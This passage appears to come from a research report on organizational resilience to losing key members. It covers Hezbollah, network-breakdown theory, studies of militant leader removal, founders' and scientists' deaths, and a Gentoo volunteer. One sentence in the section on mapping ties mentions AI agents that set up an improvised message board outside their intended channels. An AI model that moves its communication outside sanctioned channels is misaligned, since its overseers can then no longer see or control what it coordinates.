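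Hezbollah still nearly disintegrated as a fighting force after about two weeks of attacks, according to two anonymous officials with knowledge of its military operations who were interviewed for The Badil's *Distorted State* (2026). They said it survived partly because Israel delayed sending in ground troops and partly because hundreds of border fighters fought to the death while communications were down. The ceasefire in November 2024 then gave the group time to rebuild. It switched to couriers and written notes for sensitive messages, gave local units more independence, and resumed its attacks on Israel on March 2, 2026.

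Outside researchers think Hezbollah adapted, as do people close to it, who have an interest in making its recovery sound impressive. Clingendael's *From shock to adaptation* (2026) reports that the group tightened its internal organization and worked more closely with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Middle East Institute cites a US Treasury estimate that the Guards sent it more than $1 billion in 2025, which helped pay for new recruits and salaries. In Jordan's theory, this kind of support can replace people and money, although here it came from a foreign state.

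Observers disagree about how much of the old organization is left. Annahar's *The Degraded Mosaic* argues that Hezbollah had prepared its local units to keep firing after its centre was destroyed, so continued attacks may hide a loss of central control. The Alma Center's *Hezbollah* (2026), an Israeli assessment, says the group has changed from a large army to a dispersed threat. Rosenberg's *The Reorganization of Hezbollah Leadership and the Resignation of Wafiq Safa* (2026) notes reports of power struggles between Qassem's camp and hardliners.

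Hezbollah's survival fits Jordan's theory, but its near-collapse shows that a succession procedure offers limited protection when attacks remove the leader, the designated successor and much of the senior command within weeks. The council chose a new secretary-general in less than five weeks. But the group was still struggling to rebuild its command structure two years later, according to a Jerusalem Post report summarized in Naharnet's *Israeli report* (2026).

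## The case that network structure decides

Network researchers would explain Hezbollah's near-collapse by asking which members could still reach each other after the attacks, and how much of the group's communication had passed through the people it lost. Their theory comes mostly from physicists who studied computer networks, and it makes exact predictions about how many losses a network can withstand.

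### Random losses and lost hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, for an average of four links per node. In the random network, every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked, so most nodes had close to four links. The other network grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a few hubs with very many links and a large majority of nodes with only a handful. Physicists call such a network scale-free because it has no typical number of links per node.

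The researchers then deleted nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected. They measured the average number of steps between nodes and the share of the network in its largest connected group.

In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random did not lengthen the paths, while removing the 5% with the most ties doubled their length. Once the best-connected 18% had been removed, no large group remained. Under random loss, single nodes dropped off one at a time, so the network shrank but did not break apart. In the random network, path lengths grew by about the same amount whichever nodes the researchers removed, because no node mattered much more than the others.

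Real networks behaved like the network with hubs. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, losing a random 2.5% of nodes had no effect on path lengths, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them, and removing the best-connected 3% or so broke the network up. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after losing its best-connected 6.7%. In a drawing of two 130-node networks, the five best-connected nodes had direct ties to more than 60% of the nodes in the scale-free network but only 27% in the random one, which helps explain why losing hubs does so much damage.

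### How many random losses a network can bear

Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out the breaking point with a short argument. A message passed along a tie to another member can travel further only if that member has another tie to somebody new. A large connected group can therefore exist only if the members at the ends of ties have, on average, at least two ties each.

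Well-connected members turn up at the ends of ties more often. Someone with ten ties is ten times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen tie as someone with one. The average has to count each member in proportion to their ties, which gives:

κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

Here k is a member's number of ties, ⟨k⟩ is the average of k over all members, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of k². A large connected group exists if κ is greater than 2. Molloy and Reed had published the same condition in 1995, and reviews such as *Network resilience* (2020) name it after them.

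Now suppose the network loses a fraction f of its members at random. Before the losses, a member at the end of a tie had κ₀ − 1 other ties leading onward, where κ₀ is the original value of κ. Each of those ties is still useful only if the person at the other end has survived, and the chance of that is 1 − f. The network falls apart when the average number of useful onward ties drops to one:

(κ₀ − 1)(1 − f) = 1, so f = 1 − 1/(κ₀ − 1)

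In a random network, ⟨k²⟩ equals ⟨k⟩² + ⟨k⟩. With an average of four ties, ⟨k²⟩ is 16 + 4 = 20, so κ₀ is 20/4 = 5 and f is 1 − 1/(5 − 1), or 75%. The network could lose almost three quarters of its members at random before its last large group disappeared. The limit would be 50% with an average of two ties and 90% with ten.

Albert and colleagues had put the breaking point of the same random network at 28%, but the formula is more reliable. Paul, Sreenivasan and Stanley found in *Resilience of Complex Networks to Random Breakdown* that the formula was inaccurate for some networks with hubs, but they note that it holds for random ones. Albert and Barabási also use it in their later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*.

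A network with a breaking point of 75% is damaged before it loses 75% of its members. If this network lost half its members, the survivors would have two ties each on average, and about 80% of them would still belong to one connected group. With further losses, that group would shrink faster and faster. To count this earlier damage as well, some researchers prefer to add up the size of the largest group over the whole course of the losses.

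### Why hubs help against accidents and hurt under attack

Consider an invented network of 100,000 members, in which 1,000 hubs have 202 ties each and everyone else has two. The average is still four, but squaring the number of ties gives the hubs much more weight. ⟨k²⟩ is therefore 412, κ₀ is 103, and the formula puts the breaking point at about 99%. That figure is rough, given what Paul and colleagues found about networks with hubs. The breaking point is higher because, on average, 99 of every hundred members lost at random are ordinary ones with only two ties to lose, and the surviving hubs keep the rest connected.

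If the network instead loses only its hubs, it falls apart after losing 1% of its members. The hubs are part of so many ties that everyone else loses about half of their own and keeps about one each. This lowers κ to about 1.5, which is too low for a large connected group.

The same team of physicists worked out the general case in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*. Removing hubs takes away the nodes with the most ties and also leaves the remaining nodes with fewer ties. By the formula in Albert and Barabási's review, the top 1% of nodes in a network like the Internet have about 22% of all the ends of ties, and removing a few percent of the nodes would break the network.

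Barabási's textbook *Network Science* estimates these breaking points for several real networks. The middle column shows how many random losses each network would survive if the same number of ties were placed at random.

| Network | Random losses needed to break it | Same, with ties in random places | Losses needed, starting with the best connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 92% | 69% | 4% |
| Mobile phone calls | 78% | 68% | 20% |
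| Scientific collaboration | 92% | 88% | 27% |
| Film actors who have worked together | 98% | 99% | 55% |
| Power grid | 61% | 63% | 20% |

The email network depends heavily on its hubs, while hubs do not help the power grid withstand random losses. The actor network has so many ties that it stays connected even after losing half of its best-connected members. Some groups may not have such hubs. Boyer and Ramos-Fernandez report that the social networks of primates do not seem to be scale-free, although those of bottlenose dolphins and Columbian ground squirrels are.

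In *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume checked the classic results and concluded that they were true but "much less striking than generally thought". The sharpest contrasts between networks with and without hubs appear only in infinitely large networks. Removing a hub also cuts many ties at once, and if damage is measured by the number of ties cut, networks with hubs are no more fragile than random ones.

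They also found networks in which losing hubs did little harm at first. Among film actors and in a file-sharing network, the hubs were connected to each other and to many of the same less-connected members. Removing the best-connected members of the file-sharing network did no more harm than removing members at random until about 20% were gone. An organization with several hubs is therefore safer if their contacts overlap than if each hub is the only link to a separate part of it.

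Ties among ordinary members help too. *Network Science* gives the example of a star with six outer members. Linking them in a ring raises the number of ties from six to twelve, but keeps the group connected if the centre is lost. If the number of ties is limited, the best design against both accidents and attacks has one large hub and gives everyone else the same small number of ties. The hub does most of the connecting, and the other ties keep the group together if the hub is lost.

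### Groups that make new ties

All these calculations assume that nobody repairs the damage, which is unrealistic even for computer networks. Cohen and colleagues estimated that the Internet would survive the random loss of more than 99% of its nodes. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* argues that this estimate was too optimistic. It also argues that such figures are a poor guide to how the Internet holds up over time, because people fix faults as they occur.

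Some of the best evidence on how people adapt comes from radio calls on September 11, 2001. After the first plane hit the World Trade Center, staff of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey talked on handheld radios. The transcripts cover 17 units, about half of them trained for emergencies, for up to three and a half hours. A few busy people handled much of the traffic. In an earlier study, Fitzhugh and Butts deleted people from the record of calls and found, as the theory predicts, that the units stayed connected when people were deleted at random but not when the busiest were.

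In *Calling The Dead*, Livas, Renshaw and Butts (2023) simulated what might have happened if the survivors could adapt. For each unit, they fitted a statistical model to the real calls to capture who tends to call whom next. They kept the first half of the real record, silenced between 5% and 50% of the people, and simulated the next 600 calls. In some runs they silenced people at random. In others they started with the people who had made and received the most calls, with those who held official coordinating roles, or with the coordinators and then the busiest of the rest. The simulated survivors did not know who had gone, so they kept calling people who could not answer.

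The units became better connected after losing people. The average person could then get a message to 21.8% of their unit, directly or through others, compared with 11.2% in runs without losses. The increase was largest when the busiest people were missing. Of the people who had made no calls by the time of the losses, 80% went on to make some, compared with 41% in runs without losses.

The units took time to adapt. When the busiest people went silent, nearly 30% of later calls went to people who could not answer, compared with about 11% after random losses. Units trained for emergencies wasted more calls than the others, especially after losing official coordinators (23% compared with 14%). Fixed roles may therefore slow a group's adjustment, which is some evidence against Jordan's view that bureaucracy protects it. But the model did not let units appoint a new coordinator, as a working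 bureaucracy would.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the design of the simulation. Every run had 600 calls, so other people had to make the calls that the silenced people would have made. Spreading the same number of calls among more callers tends to connect more people. A real unit that had lost half its staff might have made fewer calls.

In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) used Dutch police data to simulate removing members from a real criminal network and allowed the network to replace them. They also concluded that such networks might even become stronger after targeted attacks, although reorganizing could make their members easier for the police to find.

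### Replacing a lost hub

If a group can adapt, the loss of a hub matters less when somebody else is ready to become one. Callahan, Shakarian and colleagues (2012), in *Shaping Operations to Attack Robust Terror Networks*, suggest judging this from how unevenly a group's ties are distributed:

C = Σ(d* − dᵢ) / ((N − 1)(N − 2))

Here N is the number of members, dᵢ is the number of ties member i has, and d* is the largest dᵢ. The formula adds up how many fewer ties each member has than the best-connected one. A star network scores 1 and a ring scores 0. Callahan and colleagues at the US Military Academy take a low score as a sign that the group has second-rank members with enough contacts to take over.

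This is an assumption, and it is wrong for some groups. Suppose a group of ten has two joint leaders, who are tied to each other and to the other eight members, and those eight have no ties among themselves. Either leader could replace the other at once, yet the group scores 0.78, not far from a star's score. A ring gets the best possible score, even if none of its members has ever led anything. The score also doesn't measure whether the second-rank members want the job or would be good at it.

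Spare people can matter as much as spare contacts. Livas and colleagues describe an experiment in which biologists removed the busiest workers from an ant colony. Previously inactive ants took over, and the colony stayed as active as before. When the biologists removed inactive ants instead, the colony did not rebuild its reserve. An organization that dismisses everyone who seems underused may likewise have nobody to step in when a busy person leaves.

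A group also needs time to recover. Livas and colleagues cite work by Butts and Carley showing that some organizations can repair themselves indefinitely if the gaps between losses are long compared with the time repairs take. This fits Hezbollah, which had decades to recover from the loss of a leader in 1992 but only weeks between its losses in 2024.

### Four forms of militant group

If structure decides the outcome, losing a leader should do the most harm to groups that resemble a star. In *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership*, Rowlands and Kilberg (2011) tested this on 249 militant groups that had each attempted at least ten attacks between 1970 and 2007. They sorted the groups into four forms and estimated how many attacks each group would have made if it had not lost its leader.

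| Form | Example | Attacks after losing a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Market: no formal leadership, highly decentralized | Earth Liberation Front | No clear change, except a steep fall after rare natural or accidental deaths |
| All-channel: little hierarchy, members widely linked to each other | Weather Underground | Nearly three times as many in the year after a killing, but no clear change after a capture |
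| Hub and spoke: a clear leader who relies on local commanders | Al-Qaeda | Fewer after a killing, capture or exile, in some cases by almost 90% |
| Bureaucracy: a specialized hierarchy | Palestine Liberation Organization | No clear change after a capture or exile, but a steep fall after rare natural or accidental deaths |

The hub-and-spoke groups behaved as the theory predicts. They relied on a leader to coordinate them and had no chain of command to supply a replacement. Bureaucracies also have a centre, but they coped much better. Rowlands and Kilberg suggest that bureaucracies could promote someone by routine, which is close to Jordan's explanation. If so, two groups with similar patterns of ties can respond differently because only one has rules for filling a vacancy.

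In any given year, groups with either of the two decentralized forms were nearly five percentage points more likely to end than groups with either of the two centralized forms. That is a large difference, because only about 4.5% of all groups ended in a typical year. Losing a leader had no clear effect on whether a group ended, whatever its form. A decentralized group may therefore be hard to stop by removing one person but still be more likely to die out.

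The results for each form rest on few cases. Rowlands and Kilberg warn that one or two extreme events may have produced some of them, and can't explain why bureaucracies would cope with a leader's capture but not with a natural death. But a simpler comparison of attacks before and after each loss showed that bureaucracies' attacks fell after a leader's capture. The study supports the view that structure changes the effect of a loss, but its evidence is too weak to show by how much.

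### What a map of ties leaves out

Researchers can apply the theory to a real organization only if they know who has ties to whom. Magnien and colleagues compared two maps of the Internet and found that the same losses affected them very differently, because each map covered only part of the network and the measurement method had distorted it. People are harder to map than computers, since email records miss conversations in corridors and police files contain mostly people the police have already noticed. A map of the OpenAI agents' intended channels would likewise have missed their improvised message board.

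Even a complete map can mislead if it treats all ties as equal. Someone with fifty contacts may hardly know any of them, while a colleague with five may speak to each every day. A map also omits the order in which people communicated. If Ana calls Ben, and then Carla calls Ana, the map shows a path from Carla to Ben, but Carla's news has not reached him. Livas and colleagues accounted for this order, which is one reason their figures for how many people could receive a message were so low.

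The formulas also treat members as interchangeable, so losing a specialist with rare skills and few contacts would hardly change κ. They are meant for large networks, but many oversight bodies have a few dozen staff or a board of five. In groups that small, losing one member can matter for reasons that an average does not capture.

Finally, a connected group may still be unable to do its job. The members of a board that has lost its quorum can all phone each other, but they cannot lawfully decide anything. A group can also keep working without contact. Hezbollah's border units kept fighting when they were cut off from their commanders because they already knew what to do, so for a time they could manage without the ties that a network researcher would have counted.

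## Why studies of leader removal disagree

Researchers who studied similar militant groups over much the same decades reached opposite conclusions about the effects of losing a leader. Price found that groups ended several times faster after losing a leader, and Johnston found that their wars were more likely to end that year, but Jordan found that the groups were less likely to fall apart. A group's structure may explain why it survives the loss of its leader when another group does not, but it doesn't explain why these studies disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted and what they compared.

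### Long-lived groups have more chances to lose a leader

In figures Jordan summarized for the Combating Terrorism Center, 53% of the groups that lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70% of those that didn't lose one. A gap like this can appear even if losing a leader has no effect, as an invented example shows.

Suppose there are 100 groups. Fifty last one year and fifty last more than fifteen, and each has a 10% chance of losing its leader in any year it exists. Suppose also that losing a leader doesn't affect how long a group lasts. About five of the short-lived groups lose a leader. A long-lived group has a 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, chance of keeping its leader for fifteen years, so about 40 of the 50 lose a leader in that time.

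| | Lost a leader | Did not lose a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that last one year | 5 | 45 |
| Groups that last more than fifteen years | 40 | 10 |
| All groups | 45 | 55 |
| Share gone by year fifteen | 11% | 82% |

Most of the short-lived groups ended before they had time to lose a leader, so their failures are counted in the right-hand column. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would therefore wrongly think that losing a leader protects a group.

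Medical researchers call this mistake immortal time bias. Cancer patients can receive a treatment only if they live until it starts. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* explains that patients who die while waiting count as untreated, which makes even a useless treatment seem to prolong life. A 2001 study made the same mistake when it found that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. It credited the winners with the years they lived before they won. *Do OSCAR winners live longer than less successful peers?* (2006) corrected the error, and the advantage shrank to about one year, too little to distinguish from chance.

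*The Challenges and Opportunities of Pharmacoepidemiology in Bone Diseases* suggests counting patients as untreated until the day their treatment starts. Researchers also need to compare subjects of the same age, because risk varies with age. In the invented example, 10 groups lose a leader in their first year, and 5 of them end that year. Of the 90 groups that keep their leader, 45 end. Both rates are 50%, so the false effect disappears. Price used a Cox model, which makes this comparison at every age.

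Jordan's percentages have no such correction, so time at risk probably explains part of her gap, though it is hard to say how much. She also found a 20-point gap among groups aged 20 to 30, all of which had had at least 20 years to lose a leader. Price's uncorrected percentages show the opposite pattern (71% of groups that lost a leader ended, compared with 58% of the rest), even though the same bias should have made losing a leader look protective.

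One reason may be that Price left out most of the very short-lived groups by requiring at least four attacks. A database he consulted lists 856 organizations, including Germany's Autonomous Decorators, whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at the Interior Ministry in 2001. A study that included them would count them as a group that ended without losing its leader. Price's minimum also excluded any group that collapsed after losing its leader before a fourth attack, and such groups would have supported his own argument.

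### Governments choose whom to strike

Even groups of the same age may differ in ways that affect both their survival and their leader's chances of being caught. Johnston therefore compared successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones.

A government that is winning usually controls more territory and has more informants, so it is more likely to find the leader. If the group then collapses, the capture looks decisive, even though the group was already failing. But a government may also target a leader because the group's growth worries it. If the group keeps growing, removing the leader looks useless or even harmful. Johnston thought this second pattern explained the increase in American strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas.

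These errors bias results in opposite directions, and a study can contain both. Jordan's data include many strikes on a few strong groups such as Hamas, so her results may understate the damage that losing a leader does. Price's results may overstate the damage if many of his groups were already close to defeat when they lost their leaders.

Governments also usually take other measures against a group when they remove its leader. In the roundtable by Tankel and colleagues, Craig Whiteside noted that the Pentagon's guidance after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had eight strategic objectives, and that action against terrorist leaders was only part of one. The campaign also aimed to freeze assets and end support from foreign states. If researchers record only the date of a leader's death, they may attribute the effects of these other measures to the death.

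### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

The cleanest test would be to remove leaders from randomly chosen organizations, but nobody is going to do that. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, instead studied assassination attempts on national leaders, where luck can determine whether the leader dies. In 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before the explosion of a bomb that would probably have killed him. He left to catch a train because bad weather had stopped him from flying to Berlin. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders.

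The researchers searched the archives of three American newspapers for attempts between 1875 and 2004. They left out coups, in which the attackers wanted power for themselves, and plots that came to light before anyone acted. That gave them 298 attempts, by coincidence the same as the number of cases in Jordan's 2009 study. In 251 of these the assassin actually fired the gun, set off the bomb or otherwise used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. The main analysis compared the deaths with the failures among these 251 attempts:

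effect = E[y | leader killed, X] − E[y | leader survived, X]

Here E is the average, y is the outcome, such as whether the country became a democracy, and X is the set of circumstances the researchers held constant. These included the weapon, because attempts with guns killed the leader about 30% of the time and attempts with explosives only 7%, and the number of attempts that year, because a leader who faces several is more likely to die in one of them.

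If luck decided which leaders died, countries where the leader died should have been similar beforehand to those where the leader survived. Jones and Olken compared the two groups on eight characteristics, including whether the country was a democracy, whether it was at war, and the leader's age and time in office. Only population differed by a statistically significant amount, and one such difference in eight could easily arise by chance.

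After an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year than if the autocrat had survived the attack. This gain was still present after ten years but had mostly faded after twenty. The share of leadership changes that happened lawfully, rather than through a coup, was also 19 points higher over the twenty years after the killing. In countries that were already democracies, the leader's death made no difference to either measure.

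The effect of a leader's death on a war depended on how severe the fighting already was. In conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year, it raised the probability that the fighting would intensify by 33 percentage points. In larger wars, it lowered the probability that the war would continue by 25 percentage points, but that evidence is weaker and comes mostly from before 1946. Neither result concerns militant leaders, but they suggest that studies of different conflicts may find opposite effects on violence partly because the conflicts differ in severity.

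A country that becomes a democracy has not collapsed, so these results are weak evidence about whether losing a leader destroys an organization, but better evidence about institutions. An autocrat can personally hold a political system in place, whereas a democracy has elections and laws that provide a successor. The results fit Jordan's view that settled rules protect an organization, and they come from a stronger comparison than hers.

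Comparing successful assassinations with failed ones can't show how much of the difference comes from the leader's death and how much from the failed attempt, which might make a surviving autocrat more repressive. To separate these effects, Jones and Olken compared each outcome with similar years in which nobody made an attempt. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies after an autocrat's assassination and about one point less likely after a failed attempt, so the deaths seem to account for most of the difference. This second comparison is less reliable because attempts don't happen at random. War, for example, more than doubled the chance of one.

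About three quarters of the attempts failed, so on average an attempt on an autocrat raised the chance of democracy by only about 3 percentage points. A study of all attempts could therefore find almost no effect even though successful assassinations had a large one. The researchers also found that natural and accidental deaths changed institutions only under the most extreme autocrats, and much less than assassinations did.

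Johnston borrowed this method for insurgent leaders, but luck probably played a smaller part in his cases. He included raids and sweeps, which removed the leader 64% of the time, compared with 29% for bombings. A government with good informants is more likely to find a leader at home and more likely to win the war. His main results held when he compared attempts of the same type, but some raids may still have had better intelligence than others. Jordan added that groups whose leader survived an attempt may already have lost other leaders, so they don't show how an untouched group would have fared.

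The same method has also produced the opposite result. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compared drone strikes in Pakistan that hit terrorist leaders with strikes that missed. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the next six months, ranging from 48% to 70% in those months. Rigterink attributes this to new leaders struggling to control their operatives. Johnston had found about half as many attacks when an attempt succeeded as when it failed, but that study covered the whole year of each attempt and 90 campaigns around the world. A group could attack more for some months while its new leader is weak and still be closer to defeat.

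### Collapse, fewer attacks or a shorter war

The Kurdistan Workers' Party scaled back its attacks after Turkish authorities captured its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, in 1999, as Gilsinan notes in *Here's What Often Happens After You Kill a Terrorist Leader*. It did not disband at the time. Whether researchers would call the capture a success therefore depends on whether they measure attacks or the group's collapse.

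The University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* reports that Jordan's 2009 study counted a leader's removal as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years, and that 17% of her 298 cases met that standard. In Price's data, about 30% of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years.

Some of that difference may arise because Jordan's 17% is a share of removals and Price's 30% is a share of groups. A group that loses ten leaders and collapses right after the tenth loss adds nine failures and one success to a count of removals, but only one success to a count of groups.

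Removing a leader may also be more effective than a 17% success rate suggests. Suppose 5% of militant groups would end in any year anyway, or about 10% in two years. If 17% collapse within two years of losing a leader, the loss may have done real damage, even though most removals count as failures.

Price thinks two years is too short a test because the damage can take longer to appear. Jordan replies that when a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have ended it. Both have a point, since decline can be slow, but a decade also leaves time for arrests, splits, peace talks and changes of government that could end a group.

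Counting attacks avoids the wait, but it's often unclear who carried them out. The Global Terrorism Database, one of the most widely used sources, attributes 36% of its attacks to unknown groups. If a new leader stops claiming attacks, the group will seem to have become less active even if it hasn't. Price preferred to record when groups ended, but a group can end without being defeated. In his data, the FMLN, a rebel coalition in El Salvador, ended in 1991 because it signed a peace agreement.

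Johnston asked whether a military campaign ended that year and whether the government won it. Only about 9% of his campaigns ended in a typical year, so a 27-point increase is very large. But a campaign can end while the group survives, so Johnston's findings about wars and Jordan's findings about organizations could both be right.

### Age, institutions and the missing data

Jordan and Price agree that losing a leader does much less harm to groups more than about twenty years old. Jordan suggests that Johnston may have found the opposite because Johnston split campaigns only at the ten-year mark, which put eleven-year campaigns in the same category as thirty-year ones.

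Age itself may not protect these groups. In the invented example, any group that gets past its first year will survive the loss of its leader, but only because the fragile groups have already gone. Old groups may have been sturdy from the start or become sturdier by developing rules and training deputies.

Most of these researchers think institutions are at least part of the answer. Jordan argues that bureaucracy enables a group to survive a change of leader. Price expects more instability where followers are still attached to the leader personally, though he thinks few militant groups get past that stage. The historian of terrorism Audrey Kurth Cronin, whom Gilsinan quotes, found that groups that ended after losing a leader tended to be young and hierarchical, with a cult of personality and no viable successor. Cronin therefore counts hierarchy as a weakness, while Jordan counts it as a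 strength, and the difference is probably whether the hierarchy can replace a lost leader.

The large studies have hardly measured organizational structure directly. Price's only indicator of it was whether a group had one leader or several. He admitted that this indicator was weak, and it had no clear effect. Researchers could get better data by rating each group's succession rules, records and deputies before it lost anyone. Otherwise, a researcher who already knows that a group survived may be too ready to see strong institutions in it.

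A dataset that could settle the remaining disagreements would follow every group from its first attack, including groups that disappeared within months. It would record each change of leader, its cause, and any failed attempts to remove a leader. It would also track activity, splits and survival separately, perhaps after six months, two years and ten years.

Even then, cases would be scarce. Jones and Olken found 59 assassinations in 130 years, and Johnston studied 46 successful removals, too few to divide by age, structure and type of loss at once. Militant groups also hide the facts that researchers need most. Companies and public agencies are easier to study because they usually announce who runs them and when that person leaves.

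## What lawful organizations lose when a key person leaves

An AI oversight body has more in common with a company, a laboratory or a volunteer software project than with an armed group. It can keep records, advertise a vacancy and call a former employee for help. Losses in such organizations are also easier to study fairly, because a founder's or scientist's sudden death usually has little to do with how well the work was going, whereas governments choose which militant leaders to attack.

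### Founders and hired managers

Once the founder of a small restaurant has chosen the location, the menu and the first staff, perhaps any competent person could run it. Becker and Hvide (2015) tested this idea in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, using 16,127 companies started in Norway between 1999 and 2007, each with a majority owner and at least one employee. In 205 of them, that owner died before the end of 2010. They matched each of these companies with a similar one, started in the same year, whose founder lived, and compared their performance before and after the death.

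Becker and Hvide found that a founder's death cut a company's survival by about 25% and doubled its risk of bankruptcy. The companies showed no sign of catching up even four or five years later, though the researchers had expected a dip followed by a recovery. Companies with five to eight employees suffered too, so tiny firms with no one left to run them don't explain the result.

To check whether an abrupt change of boss could do this much damage even if the successor is just as able, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their company with those of chief executives who had not. Losing a founder did far more harm. A new chief executive gets the same formal powers in both cases, so the founders must have contributed something that did not come with the job.

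The published version of the study, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths. In small startups, a founder's death mainly reduced the chance of survival. In larger ones it mainly reduced growth, and sales fell by about 60% on average. The earlier version had found weaker effects in companies more than seven years old. With the larger sample, companies more than eight years old still had a serious and lasting fall in sales, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Jordan and Price found that age protects militant groups, but it seems to protect companies less. The loss mattered less if the founder had invested in the firm but did not work there.

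Founders are not always good for a company, though. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied American startups whose investors could replace the founder. A simple comparison suggested that replacement hurt performance, probably because investors tend to replace the founders of struggling firms. Ewens and Marx then used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which affect how easily executives can move between employers. These changes altered the supply of possible successors for reasons unrelated to any one startup. In this better comparison, replacing the founder improved performance. Investors can wait to replace a founder until a suitable successor is available, which is not possible when a founder dies suddenly.

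Even a short absence hurts performance. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, linked hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. They compared each company's results in years when its chief executive was in hospital with its results in other years under the same chief executive. A ten-day stay cut operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment also fell. The absences were longer than the hospital stays, since employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who were never admitted.

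Stress from a failing business might put an executive in hospital, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. They also repeated it using only the deadliest diseases, because people are unlikely to postpone treatment for those until business is quiet. The results were similar both times. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large as for chief executives. Chief executives' absences did the most damage in family firms, in firms without a board and in industries with highly educated staff. A small AI testing office also has highly educated staff, and it may depend as heavily on its director.

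In earlier work on Danish companies, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon found that profitability, investment and sales growth fell when a chief executive died but not when a board member did. Other directors can usually cover for a colleague, at least while the board still has its quorum. But a person can be important to an organization without holding a senior title. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) used records of all American startups to study the deaths of employees who joined in the first year but were not founders. The firms that lost these employees stayed smaller for at least ten years.

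### What a leading scientist's colleagues lose

Profit is a poor measure of how well an oversight body is working, and much of its work is closer to research. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measured what happened to the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. These stars had an average of 47 coauthors on American medical school faculties, which gave 5,267 pairs of star and coauthor to study. The study matched each bereaved coauthor with someone of similar career age and publication record who had worked with a star who was still alive.

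The coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8%, with articles in frequently cited journals counted more heavily. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and output did not recover afterwards. The researchers suggest that colleagues could keep working for a while with the star's last ideas and with grants that typically ran three to five years. An oversight body could likewise publish reports for a year or two after losing its best scientist, because that person had already designed the tests.

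Azoulay and colleagues then tried to work out what the coauthors had lost. If it was the star's skilled labor, coauthors still working closely with the star should have suffered much more than occasional coauthors. They suffered only slightly more, and the difference could have been due to chance.

There was little evidence that coauthors suffered because the stars had used their connections to help them. Coauthors lost no more if the star had recently sat on a panel that awarded government grants, or had worked with people who had. They lost somewhat more if the star had linked many other scientists, but again the difference was too small to separate from chance. These results fit poorly with the view that a person's place in the network determines how much their loss will hurt.

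The clearest differences in coauthors' losses were related to ideas. Those whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost 12.2% of their output. Those who had worked with the most heavily cited stars also lost more, but those who had worked with the best-funded stars did not. Working at the same institution made no difference. Azoulay and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, and they could not test whether the stars had influenced journal editors. Still, the results suggest that a colleague's contacts and access to money are easier to replace than their judgment about what to study next.

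### Newcomers after a star's death

A scientist's death can hurt close colleagues while creating opportunities for other researchers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, some sudden and some after long illnesses. They used a program that groups articles by topic to identify 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had worked, and compared those fields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists had not died.

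| Who wrote the articles | Change in the number of articles after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Former collaborators | Down 20.7% |
| Everyone else | Up 8.6% |
| All authors | Up about 5%, which could be due to chance |

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles in these fields, so a modest increase in everyone else's output could outweigh the decline in theirs. Most of the extra articles came from scientists who had done little or no work in the field before, rather than from the star's old rivals. These newcomers worked on the field's central problems but drew on research from outside it. The number of articles by non-collaborators among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise.

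The stars had apparently not used official power to keep outsiders out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that awarded government grants, and only three edited a journal. The influx was larger where the star had been more eminent, so the researchers think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. Fewer outsiders arrived where the star's surviving collaborators were a close-knit group or had influence over funding and journals.

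A field of science can recover in this way because anyone with a laboratory can enter it. A government testing office has a fixed number of posts and may be the only body with access to certain AI models. When it loses its leading scientist, outsiders can bring in new ideas only if the office hires them or gives them access to the models.

### Alice and the Gentoo bug reports

Gentoo is a version of the Linux operating system built largely by volunteers. Users report faults in a shared database, and someone has to check each report, look for duplicates and pass it to a developer who can fix the fault. From late 2004, one volunteer gradually took over most of this work. Zanetti, Scholtes and colleagues (2013) call her Alice in *The Rise and Fall of a Central Contributor*. They analysed 140,216 reports filed between January 2002 and April 2012, and Alice and two other long-standing contributors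 answered their questions in detail.

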